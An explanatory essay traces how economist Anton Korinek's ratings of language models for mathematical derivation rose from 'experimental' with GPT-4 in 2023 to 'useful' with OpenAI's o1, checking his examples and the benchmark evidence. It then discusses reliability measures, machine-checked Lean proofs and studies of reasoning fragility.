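# Anton Korinek's reassessment of mathematical derivation by language models

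## Why Korinek rated derivation as experimental in 2023

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, regularly updates a guide for economists on using large language models (LLMs) in research. An LLM, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned to follow instructions. The guide covers mathematical derivation, the chain of steps from an economic model's assumptions to a result such as a demand function. In September 2023, Korinek gave LLMs his lowest grade for derivation, "experimental". Fifteen months later, in *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason*, Korinek (2024) raised the grade. He described reasoning by LLMs as a recent breakthrough and gave OpenAI's new o1 models as the example.

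### The living article and its grades

The Darden School of Business' faculty profile, *Anton Korinek*, lists a doctorate from Columbia, professorships in the University of Virginia's economics department and business school, and the directorship of an initiative on the economics of transformative AI. He worked on financial crises before turning to AI in 2015, as Cole reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He now leads research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is first author, with Jones and colleagues, of a working paper from its institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). That tie is relevant when weighing what he writes about AI today, but in 2023 he listed posts at Virginia, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, among others, and none at an AI company.

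Korinek's guide began in February 2023 as a working paper with 25 use cases, *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (2023). The Journal of Economic Literature published a version that December. *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023), as that version is titled, sorts the uses into six areas: ideation and feedback, writing, background research, coding, data analysis, and mathematical derivations. Korinek calls it a "living paper". The economist David Romer asked him to commit to updates twice a year, and he has posted three, in June 2024, December 2024 and August 2025.

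A table near the end grades every task on a three-step scale:

- **Experimental** (an empty circle): results are inconsistent and need significant human oversight.
- **Useful** (a half-full circle): the output needs oversight but will probably save time.
- **Highly useful** (a full circle): the tool works as expected most of the time and will definitely save time.

In September 2023, Korinek rated setting up models and explaining models, both in the mathematics category, as useful, and deriving equations as experimental. Literature research was the only other task in the table rated experimental, which is marked by an empty circle.

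Korinek labels the column of ratings "my subjective rating", and for mathematics he prints two conversations and reports no success rate. The conversations are repeatable in principle, because he published the code and ran them on a fixed June 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. But the scale measures how much a tool helps an experienced economist, which is not quite the same as how often the tool is correct. Someone who can check a derivation quickly may find even an unreliable assistant useful. Korinek makes this point about first-order conditions, the equations that come from setting derivatives to zero. He would never send them to a human research assistant while writing a paper, because of the delay, but he finds an instant answer useful even with occasional mistakes.

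### Predicting text one piece at a time

LLMs generate text one token at a time, which is a reason to expect trouble with long derivations. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model splits the text so far into tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. After "the sky is", for instance, "blue" and "cloudy" get high probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text, whether the output is a sentence or an equation.

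An error in line three of a derivation becomes part of the text from which the model predicts line four. Nothing checks the algebra as the model writes, and a basic LLM cannot go back and revise what it has written. Korinek later compared the process to a stream of consciousness. In the 2023 article, he cited work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues showing that LLMs struggle with complex multistep reasoning.

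A little arithmetic shows how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that nobody corrects them. Then all n steps are right with probability

p^n.

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.98, a 30-step derivation is free of errors with probability 0.98^30, or about 0.55. With p = 0.999, the figure is about 0.97. The chance of at least one mistake reaches 50 percent after about 34 steps for the less accurate system and nearly 700 for the more accurate one. An economist looking at single lines would hardly notice the difference between 98 and 99.9 percent accuracy, but it makes a full page of algebra much more reliable.

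Both assumptions are simplifications. If errors cluster in hard problems, more derivations are error-free than the formula predicts for the same average p, and the failures are concentrated in the rest. If the model catches its own mistakes, the formula underestimates its success rate, but in 2023 that task fell mostly to the user.

### GPT-4 and the consumer's problem

Korinek's test of derivation is a standard exercise from undergraduate microeconomics. A consumer with income M buys quantities x₁ and x₂ of two goods at prices p₁ and p₂. The consumer has CES preferences, short for constant elasticity of substitution: when the relative price changes by one percent, the ratio of the quantities bought changes by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting point. GPT-4 set the problem up correctly:

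maximize (αx₁^ρ + (1−α)x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), subject to p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ M.

Here α is the weight on good 1, and ρ governs how easily one good replaces the other.

Korinek then asked for a solution. GPT-4 formed the Lagrangian, which attaches a multiplier λ to the budget constraint, and differentiated it. Writing A for the common factor (αx₁^ρ + (1−α)x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ−1), its conditions for the two goods were

αx₁^(ρ−1)·A = λp₁

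(1−α)x₂^(ρ−1)·A = λp₂,

together with the budget constraint. All of this is right. GPT-4 stopped there, with the remark that solving the equations would give the optimal quantities, so Korinek asked it for the demand functions.

The natural move is to divide one condition by the other, which removes A and λ. The result should be

(α/(1−α))·(x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂.

GPT-4 left out the factor α/(1−α) and wrote

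(x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂.

Every later line follows correctly from that wrong one, and the derivation ends with

x₁ = M / (p₁ + p₂·(p₂/p₁)^(1/(ρ−1)))

and a matching expression for x₂, which GPT-4 presented as the consumer's demand functions without any sign of doubt. When Korinek pointed out the missing α terms, GPT-4 started over, repaired that mistake and made a new one in the next line.

The correct answer takes only a few more symbols. Let σ = 1/(1−ρ), the elasticity of substitution. Solving the correct ratio condition for relative quantities gives

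x₁/x₂ = (α/(1−α))^σ·(p₂/p₁)^σ.

Substituting this into the budget constraint gives the demands:

x₁ = M / (p₁ + p₂·((1−α)p₁/(αp₂))^σ)

x₂ = M / (p₂ + p₁·(αp₂/((1−α)p₁))^σ).

Suppose α = 0.8, ρ = 0.5, both prices are 1 and income is 100. Then σ = 2 and (0.8/0.2)² = 16, so the consumer should buy 16 times as much of good 1 as of good 2, or about 94.1 units of good 1 and 5.9 of good 2. GPT-4's formula omits this factor and gives 50 units of each. Utility is 68 with the correct purchases and 50 with GPT-4's. Because utility here is proportional to income, the mistake hurts the consumer as much as losing about 26 percent of the budget.

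The error is hard to catch because the wrong formula passes the usual quick checks. The quantities it gives use up exactly the consumer's income, stay the same when all prices and income double, and have the correct elasticity of substitution. The only sign of the mistake is that α is missing, so a consumer who cares almost entirely about good 1 buys the same basket as one who values both goods equally. The formula is right when α is one half, so a user who tested it with equal weights would find nothing wrong. Korinek concluded that GPT-4 could at best serve as a writing assistant that types a lot of mathematics quickly and "needs very careful oversight".

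### An explanation with two errors

Korinek gave explaining a model the better grade, though his example is less reassuring than that grade. He pasted in the equations of the Ramsey growth model, without naming it, and asked GPT-4 what they were and how each step led to the next. In this model, a household chooses consumption C over time to maximize discounted utility, the integral of e^(−ρt)U(C), where ρ now stands for the rate at which the household discounts the future. Capital K grows by the output F(K,L) left after depreciation δK and consumption.

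GPT-4 recognized the model and gave a mostly sound account of it. Korinek flags one mistake. The standard method forms an expression called the Hamiltonian, here

H = e^(−ρt)U(C) + λ[F(K,L) − δK − C],

where λ is the shadow price of capital, the value of having one more unit of it. The optimum requires that the derivative of H with respect to consumption be zero. The derivative with respect to capital must instead equal −λ̇, the negative of the rate at which λ changes. GPT-4 wrote that both derivatives are set to zero. The pasted equations had this condition right, and further down GPT-4 described it correctly in words, so its explanation contradicted both the prompt and itself.

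There is a second problem on the page, and this one was in the prompt. Differentiating the Hamiltonian above with respect to C gives

e^(−ρt)U'(C) = λ.

The pasted equations have U'(C) = λ, without the discount factor. GPT-4 repeated this condition and gave an intuition for it, and Korinek's commentary does not mention the omission. The condition would be correct if λ measured value at the current date, but then the equation for λ̇ would need an extra term in ρ, which the pasted equation lacks.

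Because of the slip, the discount rate drops out of the consumption path when the printed conditions are combined. Consumption then stops growing only when the marginal product of capital has fallen to δ, rather than to δ + ρ, as it should for an impatient household. With depreciation of 5 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and a capital exponent of one third in the production function, the mistaken version has a long-run capital stock about twice the correct one. Korinek warns students that an LLM "is not an infallible tutor". His example supports this warning more strongly than he intended, since a tutor who walks a student through each step ought to stop at one that does not follow. It also shows how easily an expert reader can miss an error in familiar notation, which is a problem for any grade that depends on human oversight.

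### Why the mathematics was weak

Korinek attributes the poor performance to training text that contained comparatively little mathematics and to mathematics requiring high-level abstractions, which were difficult for LLMs at the time. He infers from the CES conversation that GPT-4 lacked the abstract representations needed to do mathematics "at a consistent level".

The example doesn't fully support that inference. GPT-4 chose the right method, differentiated a messy function correctly and then dropped a factor when dividing. Most teachers would attribute the same mistake in a student to carelessness rather than a missing concept. A model with a modest error rate at each step that didn't check its work would produce the same transcript. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 lacked a concept or just slipped, but the answer affects what to expect next, because a system that makes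 occasional slips may need only a way to check itself.

For broader evidence, Korinek turned to a systematic test, *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023). Its 709 prompts ranged from school algebra to graduate exercises in functional analysis, topology and probability, and included olympiad problems, integrals and proofs with gaps to fill. The researchers, who ranged from master's degree holders to professors, graded all 1,636 answers by hand. A score of 1 meant that the model had misunderstood the question, 2 that it had understood but answered entirely wrongly, and 5 that the answer was completely correct. They set the pass mark at 3.5.

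These results are now history, but they record what an economist could expect in 2023:

| Model | Prompts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 9 January 2023 | 709 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT, 30 January 2023 | 709 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4 | 170 (a representative subset) | 4.15 |

The January 9 version of ChatGPT gave a perfect answer to only a quarter of the prompts. When asked to prove that the sum of two compact sets is compact, the later January version called the statement false and gave as a counterexample a square, which is compact. The answers almost never expressed uncertainty, even when they were completely wrong, so a confident tone was no sign that an answer was correct. On a small set of olympiad problems, asking ChatGPT to work step by step or wording the task more explicitly reduced wrong statements and computations but increased faulty logic, and the average score barely changed.

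Korinek cites the study for the finding that GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, was well below an average graduate student in mathematics. His own examples used GPT-4, which did much better. It passed everywhere except on olympiad problems and one chapter of graduate functional analysis, and Frieder and colleagues judged it usable for undergraduate mathematics, which includes the CES problem. These results are compatible with Korinek's lowest grade because a derivation with one missing factor can still earn a 4 in the study, meaning "mostly correct", while an economist who needs the demand function can't use one that is only mostly correct. The study also found that GPT-4 still made mistakes in seemingly simple calculations, as it did with α in the CES problem.

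The study tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on integrals from an earlier project by Guillaume Lample and François Charton, who had trained a transformer, the same general kind of network that underlies LLMs, specifically on symbolic mathematics. ChatGPT averaged 2.51, and GPT-4 scored 3.50, exactly the pass mark. Lample and Charton's system had solved nearly all of a set of 500 such integrals. This kind of network could therefore learn to do the calculations when its training concentrated on them, which supports Korinek's point about the shortage of mathematics in the training text. The comparison is weaker evidence about abstraction, because integrating a formula is a narrower skill than building an economic model.

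### A verdict with a date on it

Korinek did not present the weakness as permanent. He wrote of "current" systems and of what they could do "at the time of writing", and he dated the ratings to September 2023. He cited the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and work by Kimia Noorbakhsh and colleagues on tuning language models for mathematical tasks, and he said that collections like the one from Frieder and colleagues would help train better models. The computing power used to train the leading models had been doubling about every six months, and he expected that to continue for at least several years. He therefore advised researchers to get to know even the experimental capabilities, and he closed the article by speculating about AI systems that might one day do their own research.

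In the first update, *LLMs Level Up*, published in May 2024, Korinek (2024) raised literature research to useful but left deriving equations at experimental, commenting that the mathematical ability of LLMs was "growing but still limited". He named the newly released GPT-4o as the most capable public model, but the update's mathematical examples are still the GPT-4 conversations from 2023, including the dropped α.

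## What changed his assessment in December 2024

After that update, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Korinek soon called the new capability a breakthrough. In a draft of *Fall 2024 Update of Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek 2024) dated 17 October, he explained how o1 worked and reproduced its test scores, but still rated deriving equations as "experimental". He raised the rating to "useful" in the November draft and kept it there in the version published in December.

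Between the two drafts, Korinek added two conversations with o1-preview. In one, the model derived an equation for interest rates, and in the other it wrote code to solve the Ramsey model. This suggests that his own use of the model persuaded him more than OpenAI's scores did. But he raised several other grades in the same revision, so he may simply not have updated the table by October.

### How a reasoning model works

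Basic LLMs have difficulty revising their own text. One remedy is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before answering. Korinek takes an example from Wei and colleagues, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 27. When the researchers guided it to show its working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. An LLM's earlier output becomes part of its input, so the model could use the 3 in the next step instead of doing the whole calculation in a single prediction.

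In a plain chain of thought, the model does not return to earlier steps. Yao and colleagues proposed a "tree of thoughts", in which the model suggests several possible next steps, evaluates them and continues from the most promising. In a derivation, the model could try one substitution, find that it makes the algebra too complicated and choose another.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. Mathematics suits this method because a program can often check the final answer. In *The promise of reasoning models*, the research group Epoch AI argues that such training will make AI superhuman mainly at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to break down tricky steps, recognize and correct its mistakes, and try a different approach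 when the current one wasn't working.

Before writing its response, o1 generates reasoning tokens, which takes from a few seconds to several minutes. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning. It gives several reasons for withholding the rest, including competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. The derivation an economist sees is therefore a write-up, and may not follow the steps the model took to find the result.

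OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with the computation used for training and, separately, with the computation used for answering. Its charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain requires multiplying the amount used. Korinek points out that training LLMs used to cost orders of magnitude more than generating answers, whereas o1 adds a substantial cost to every question. At the time, OpenAI offered o1 only to paying customers and limited their weekly queries.

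Part of this account is Korinek's inference. OpenAI had not published the architecture, and he writes that the company "seems to have employed" reinforcement learning to refine both chain of thought and a form of tree search. In its post, OpenAI confirms the reinforcement learning and the chain of thought but doesn't mention tree search. A model can backtrack and try another approach within one long chain of thought, without keeping several branches open and comparing them. Three of the o1 researchers discussed such backtracking in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

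### The interest-rate derivation

Korinek's main example is a task that he describes as "far beyond the capabilities of earlier LLMs". He gave o1-preview an equation that links the interest rate on new long-term debt, Rᴺₜ, to current and expected future short-term rates, Rₜ, Rₜ₊₁ and so on:

1/(Rᴺₜ + δ) = Eₜ Σ (1−δ)^i / [(1+Rₜ)(1+Rₜ₊₁)…(1+Rₜ₊ᵢ)], summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

The right side is the value today, discounted at the short-term rates, of debt that pays 1 next period, 1−δ the period after, and so on. Eₜ is the expectation given what people know at time t. The left side is the value of the same payments discounted at one constant rate. The long-term rate is therefore the constant rate that gives the debt the same price.

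Equations like this are awkward inside a larger model, so economists often linearize them: they replace the equation by a straight-line approximation near a steady state, here a constant interest rate R*. Log-linearization does the same in percentage deviations. Korinek asked for a log-linearization, with lowercase letters for deviations from R*. After 53 seconds, o1-preview returned

rᴺₜ = (1−k) Σ k^s rₜ₊ₛ, summed over s = 0, 1, 2, …, where k = (1−δ)/(1+R*).

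The coefficients are right. On the left side, a small rise rᴺₜ in the long-term rate lowers the value by rᴺₜ/(R*+δ)². On the right side, term i equals k^i/(1+R*) in the steady state and falls by the fraction (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ᵢ)/(1+R*). The deviation rₜ₊ₛ affects term s and every later term, so its total weight is k^s + k^(s+1) + …, or k^s/(1−k). Equating the two changes gives

rᴺₜ/(R*+δ)² = Σ k^s rₜ₊ₛ / [(1+R*)²(1−k)].

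Since 1−k = (R*+δ)/(1+R*), this simplifies to o1-preview's formula. The weights (1−k)k^s add up to one, as they should, because a permanent one-point rise in short-term rates raises the long-term rate by one point.

A numerical check gives the same verdict. With R* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the long-term rate rises by the following amounts, in percentage points, when people know the path of short-term rates in advance:

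| Change in the short-term rate | o1-preview's formula | Exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1 point today only | 0.0594 | 0.0594 |
| Up 1 point next period only | 0.0559 | 0.0558 |
| Up 1 point permanently | 1 | 1 |
| Up 5 points for ten periods | 2.29 | 2.60 |

The gap in the last row is normal for a linear approximation when the change is large, and a human economist's linearization would have it too.

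The derivation does have flaws. The most serious is that the expectation operator Eₜ disappears halfway through, although o1-preview's explanation still refers to "expected" future deviations. The omission carries over to Korinek's follow-up question, in which he asked for a relation between one period and the next. The model answered

rᴺₜ = k rᴺₜ₊₁ + (1−k) rₜ,

where the first term should be k Eₜrᴺₜ₊₁. As printed, today's two rates determine tomorrow's long-term rate exactly, which leaves no room for news. That is harmless in a model without uncertainty and wrong in one with it. In fairness to o1-preview, Korinek's follow-up request left out the expectation as well.

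The model also approximates (1−δ)^i by e^(−iδ) but never uses the approximation, which may reflect the gap between the hidden work and the write-up. It works with plain differences from R*, although Korinek had asked for logs. The coefficients are the same either way, because both rates have the same steady state and dividing every deviation by the same number doesn't affect them. Korinek doesn't list these slips, though he calls some of the steps "a bit clumsy".

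Korinek's own caveats matter more for the grade. He told o1-preview in the prompt that the two rates share a steady state, and the model struggled without this hint. The fact takes only a line or two to derive. If every short-term rate is R*, the right side is a geometric series that adds up to 1/(R*+δ), so the long-term rate must also be R*. Even with the hint, the model occasionally made mistakes in derivations like this one, but it could often correct them when Korinek pointed them out. He already knew how the derivation should go when he gave the hint and pointed out the mistakes.

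### The Ramsey model, a year later

The interest-rate problem was new in 2024, so it doesn't directly show how much had changed. The Ramsey growth model allows a closer comparison. In 2023 Korinek asked ChatGPT's Advanced Data Analysis, a tool in which GPT-4 writes and runs code, to simulate it. The tool could trace capital and consumption from given starting values, but it couldn't find the right starting value for consumption, which is the hard part. History fixes the initial capital stock, while the household chooses its initial consumption, and only one choice leads to the steady state. If the household consumes slightly more, it eventually runs down its capital, and if slightly less, it accumulates capital without end. The tool still failed after Korinek reminded it of this requirement.

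In 2024 Korinek asked o1-preview, in a single sentence, for Python code that solves the model with standard parameter values. The response took 34 seconds. The code uses a shooting method, which guesses initial consumption, simulates 100 periods, and adjusts the guess until capital ends at its steady-state level. He printed the plots, which show capital and consumption levelling off as they should.

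The equations in the code are correct. Capital stops growing when its marginal product equals depreciation plus the discount rate, 0.05 + 0.04, which gives a capital stock of about 5.58 and consumption of about 1.34 per person. The discount rate is in the right place, unlike in the equations that GPT-4 had explained without objection. The code makes capital reach the steady state at period 100, though strictly it should approach it forever. With these parameters, the remaining gap shrinks by about 7 percent per period near the steady state, so this shortcut makes almost no difference.

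o1-preview clearly improved on GPT-4's performance on the same task. Because this is a textbook task, o1-preview may have relied partly on worked solutions in its training data. But GPT-4 was presumably trained on much of the same material and failed even with a reminder.

### What the exam scores measure

Korinek supports his examples with a chart of OpenAI's test results. In the chart, GPT-4o scores 13.4 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while o1-preview scores 56.7 percent and o1 scores 83.3 percent. According to OpenAI's appendix, these scores are based on majority votes, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The scores for a single answer are lower.

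| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

According to a note under Korinek's chart, solid bars show single answers and shaded areas show votes, but the printed numbers are for the votes. He also writes that o1 performed at the level of the top 500 contestants. OpenAI based that claim on a different procedure, in which o1 produced 1,000 answers and a learned scoring function ranked them. This raised the score from 11.1 of the 15 questions for a single answer to 13.9, or 93 percent.

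An economist usually asks once, so the first column is the relevant one. It still shows an eightfold gain from GPT-4o to o1. However, Korinek's examples came from o1-preview, which got fewer than half the questions right on a single attempt. OpenAI released the full o1 only in December, after the November date he gives for his ratings. The exam also differs from derivation. AIME answers are whole numbers, which makes voting easy, and a candidate can reach the right number through a faulty argument, whereas an economist needs the argument to be sound too.

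### Missing abstractions or no chance to revise

Korinek had also changed his explanation of the earlier failures. In 2023 he blamed a shortage of mathematics in the training text and a lack of abstract representations. In the 2024 section on reasoning, he emphasized the difficulty of going back. His October draft had called going back "impossible" for LLMs, but he softened this to "hard" for basic LLMs.

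Revision can make a large difference even if the model's first attempt at each step is no better than before. A 30-step derivation with 98 percent accuracy per step has a 55 percent chance of being free of errors. If the model finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to about 94 percent. This improvement depends on the model checking its work reliably. Korinek cites a report by Jones in which scientists who were impressed by o1 also noted that its chains of thought can increase the risk of made-up content.

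The best evidence for the new diagnosis is that o1 improves when it spends longer on a question. Its training is finished by then, so it can't be acquiring new abstractions and must be making better use of those it already has. o1 also improves with more training, but this is harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning may have taught the model more mathematics as well as giving it practice in checking its work.

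If GPT-4o had mostly made random slips on the AIME, its wrong answers would have been scattered, and the correct answer would often have won a majority vote among 64 attempts even if it appeared only a fifth of the time. Voting raised its score by just four points, so on most questions its failures were evidently not just random slips. AIME questions are much harder than the consumer's problem, though, and carelessness remains a plausible explanation for the missing α there.

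Some evidence also suggested that abstraction remained a weakness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasts the model's high AIME scores with its modest ones on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. o1's success supports the second diagnosis as at least a large part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the first.

### Two grades for the same task

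Korinek dates his new ratings to November 2024. He raises the rating for deriving equations by one step, from experimental to useful, and marks the upgrade with a plus sign in the table. Setting up models and explaining models stay at useful, so all three mathematical tasks now have the same rating.

In the text that introduces the table, however, he writes that o1 is "highly useful for deriving equations". "Highly useful" is the name of the top grade, and he seems to mean that grade, because in the same passage he also calls LLMs highly useful for writing, explaining and debugging code, tasks that have full circles in the table. The mismatch is already in Korinek's November draft, so the journal's typesetters didn't cause it.

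The section on mathematical derivations is even less consistent. It opens with the previous update's assessment, "growing but still limited". In a status note, Korinek then writes that o1 "marks a breakthrough" and that the mistakes shown below the note are no longer a challenge for the model. The GPT-4 conversations from 2023 follow with their original commentary. Korinek includes no attempt by o1 at the consumer's problem, so readers can't check for themselves whether o1 avoids the missing α.

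The grade in the table fits his evidence better, since the model needed a hint, sometimes still made mistakes and often corrected them only when asked. He also cites work by Mirzadeh and colleagues showing that small changes to a problem could still lower o1's performance.

### What a few examples can establish

One correct derivation shows that a model can produce one, but it is little evidence of how often the model will do so. If Korinek's two conversations had been his only attempts, and both counted as successes, the results would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would take 59 successes in a row to lower that limit below 5 percent.

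These were also not his only attempts. Korinek reports failures with and without the hint but doesn't count them, and he chose which conversations to print. That is reasonable in a practical guide meant to show colleagues what has become possible, and his candour about the failures makes the examples more informative. But "occasionally" could mean one derivation in five or one in fifty, which is a large difference for an economist with a page of algebra to check.

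A set of problems chosen in advance avoids some of this difficulty. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes such a test, in which o1-preview became the first model to solve every text-based reasoning puzzle from the newsletter's earlier articles. The result supports Korinek's view that reasoning had improved, but the puzzles, such as whether 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters, did not test a long derivation.

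## Whether the gain in reliability has held up

In August 2025, Korinek made a stronger claim about mathematics than in his previous update. *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025) is mostly about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. He also compares traditional LLMs, reasoning models and agentic chatbots on each kind of research task, using short phrases instead of circles. For complex mathematics, he calls traditional LLMs unreliable but says reasoning models solve "multi-step problems and formal proofs at PhD level".

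Korinek's evidence is mostly about the hardest problems models can solve, rather than how often they get ordinary derivations right. He cites a gathering in June 2025 at which leading mathematicians found that the best reasoning models could solve some of the hardest solvable problems. He also cites the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, where an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think both performed at gold-medal level. Olympiad contestants write out full proofs, so the result is better evidence of sound argument than o1's scores on the AIME, where only the final number counts. Korinek concludes that these systems probably surpass all but a handful of the world's scientists in mathematics.

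Korinek offers less that is new on derivation itself. He says reasoning models can do log-linearization and optimal control, but the worked example he points to is still o1-preview's Ramsey code from 2024. He also warns that agents can be brittle when a prompt's wording changes slightly, and that they struggle with economic reasoning at a researcher's level.

Korinek discloses an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory board. Anthropic sells the kind of models he was assessing, though the olympiad results he cites came from its competitors' models. In May 2026, the journal's page for Korinek's guide still listed the August 2025 paper as the newest update.

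### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

A single accuracy score doesn't separate peak ability from reliability, but two related measures do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use both. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k counts it only if all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

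pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

With four tries, the two measures are far apart unless p is close to one:

| Chance of success on one try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

Solving a famous problem takes only one successful attempt, even if a hundred others fail. An economist who asks for a derivation once and builds on the answer depends on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, and a paper that uses four such derivations depends on p^4. A model can therefore solve a problem that defeated every human expert and still be a poor choice for a page of algebra that nobody will check.

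### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The peak mathematical ability of language models has risen far beyond olympiad level since Korinek wrote. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science.

The conjecture concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula contains n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". The puzzle is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the conjecture is that the exponent must stay proportional to n. That is, for some fixed δ greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

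Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm uses no randomness, and it also solves the harder problem of counting the satisfying assignments, not just detecting whether one exists. An internal Claude model discovered the result. OpenAI published its own manuscript. Many claims that particular problems are too hard to solve quickly relied on the exponential time hypothesis, but its refutation does not show that P equals NP or give a practical shortcut for every hard problem (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

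Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Kelly and colleagues mention two more such results from 2026. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

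Korinek's reassessment has held up on peak ability, and "at PhD level" now understates what the best models can do, because few people with a PhD ever settle a question that their field has left open for 27 years.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It would have rejected a proof that lost the factor of α/(1−α), as GPT-4's derivation did, however confident the surrounding text sounded.

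A checker like this makes an unreliable model much more useful. The 30-step derivation from before, with 98 percent accuracy per step, has a 55 percent chance of being free of errors. Five independent attempts have a 98 percent chance of including at least one correct derivation, and the kernel can pick it out. Without a checker, an economist would have to work out which of the five to trust. This is also why formal proofs of famous theorems reveal little about a model's reliability on a single attempt.

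The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but it can't determine whether that statement is the one the author had in mind. Suppose someone translating the consumer's problem into Lean leaves out the preference weights and writes utility as (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ). GPT-4's demand function, which is wrong for the original problem, is correct for this one, so Lean would accept a proof of it. The kernel would also accept a proof that GPT-4's quantities use up the consumer's income, which is true but doesn't show that the consumer would choose them. If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

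The 3-SAT proofs raise the same issue. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. It also quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on AI models, without any automatic check, to confirm that the formal proof matches the published text. OpenAI recruited three unpaid academics, who are running a human review.

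This concerns whether the English descriptions match the theorems that Lean checked, and casts no doubt on the theorems themselves. Two different statements about the hypothesis can sound much alike. "One algorithm beats 2^(δn) for every δ" is stronger than "for every δ, some algorithm beats 2^(δn)", because the second allows a different algorithm for each δ. Either would refute the hypothesis, but only the stronger one matches the title of Anthropic's paper. Reading a formal statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, though the reader also has to check the definitions it uses.

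### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Most derivations that economists get from a chatbot come as ordinary text without a Lean proof, so the model's error rate still matters. In December 2024, Korinek cited a study suggesting that models were less reliable than their benchmark scores indicated. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) examined whether LLMs reason through arithmetic word problems or match them to similar problems in their training data.

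They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, and turned each into a template with adjustable names and numbers. Each template produced 50 versions, for 5,000 questions in all. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with an added fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, giving each of them eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

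| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at listed current prices, and the question adds that prices were 10 percent lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

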